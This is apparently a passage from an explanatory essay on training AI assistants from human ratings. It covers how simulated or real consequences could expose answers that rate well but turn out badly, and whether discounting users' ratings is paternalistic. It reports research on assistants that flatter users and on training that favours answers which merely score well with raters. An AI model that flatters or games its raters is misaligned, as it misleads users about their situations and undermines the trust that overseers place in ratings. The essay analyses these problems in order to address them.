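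The weak point is that someone has to know the consequences or simulate them correctly. Suppose the simulation reveals the laptop's failure with probability p, and otherwise wrongly shows it working, so that the customer still gives the false answer a 9. Its average rating is then:

2p + 9(1 - p) = 9 - 7p

This falls below the honest answer's 7 when p is greater than 2/7, or about 29%. So if the reward model learned average ratings, even a fairly poor simulation would be enough for the honest answer to score higher. If it learned from pairwise comparisons, the honest answer would win a comparison only when the simulation revealed the failure, so p would have to exceed 50% for it to win most of them. The threshold is higher because comparisons, as in the funeral example, leave out how much the difference between the answers matters.

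Errors that always go in the same direction are worse. An AI model simulating the sister's reaction might predict that people will be moved by long, warm letters. Raters who saw these reactions would favour the warm draft for a reason unrelated to the real sister, and training would push the assistant towards letters that do well in the simulation. The researchers acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when the consequences unfold in several stages over a long time, as they do in a family quarrel.

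Developers can wait for real outcomes instead of simulating them. An assistant could ask the brother two weeks later how his sister had responded and whether he would send the same letter again. Many people wouldn't reply, and those with very good or very bad results might be the most likely to. Luck also affects the outcome, because a thoughtful letter can arrive on a bad day. Developers would therefore need many cases and should randomly assign which kind of answer people receive. They also shouldn't treat every drop in a person's rating as regret, since raters often change their judgments within days even when nothing has happened.

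### Who decides what counts as a benefit

A serious objection to testing ratings this way is that people may know their own interests better than a researcher with an outcome measure does. A man whose sister has bullied him for years isn't necessarily worse off because an assistant left him less willing to apologise to her. If he liked the answer, it is paternalistic for a developer to discard his rating because he scored badly on "willingness to repair". The developer would be replacing his view of his own life with someone else's, despite knowing far less about the family than he does.

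METR's follow-up gives the objection some support. Some developers turned down paid work rather than do half of it without AI. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. These developers may have been right that AI saved them a lot of time, or they may have cared more about how tiring the work was, which a measure of hours alone would miss.

Sharma and colleagues take the objection seriously too. They write that the high ratings they found could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, and they don't regard deference as harmful in itself. They also argue that people have to discover their own values, so an assistant that replaces a user's values with ones its developer considers better would cause the problem they are studying. They make an exception for someone in an acute crisis, whose immediate safety they put first.

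But the objection doesn't apply equally to all the evidence. Wen and colleagues' evaluators wanted to find the right answer and earned more money when they did. METR's developers were estimating a quantity, not expressing a taste, when they said AI had saved them 20% of their time, and their estimate was wrong. The users who regretted sending messages written by an assistant rejected the results by their own standards. Correcting for errors like these helps people get what they wanted, so it is hard to call paternalistic.

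The objection is much stronger for Cheng and colleagues' results. Whether someone should apologise depends partly on values, and the forum's verdict is only the opinion of a group of strangers. For false beliefs, the objection's strength is somewhere in between. A man who wrongly believes he is under surveillance won't express regret while he still believes it, so a developer can't rely on him to complain. The developer needs outside evidence about the facts, but that evidence doesn't entitle the developer to decide what the man should do about his colleagues.

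A developer can leave a rating out of training without refusing anyone an answer. For example, a developer can stop rewarding unrequested flattery and still let people ask for encouragement. The assistant could ask the brother whether he wants comfort, a frank opinion or just a draft, and raters could then judge how well the answer met that request.

A developer can also test whether people would stand by their ratings if they knew more. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people's preferences may change once they can see the flattery, as they do when people learn that a friend's praise was insincere. To test this, a developer could have people rate a flattering and a frank answer about a conflict of their own, then tell a random half what the experiments found and have everyone rate the answers again a week later. If the informed group moved towards the frank answer, their first ratings would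 be a poor guide to what they want. If they still preferred the flattering one, the developer would need a better reason to overrule them than a low score on a scale the developer had chosen.
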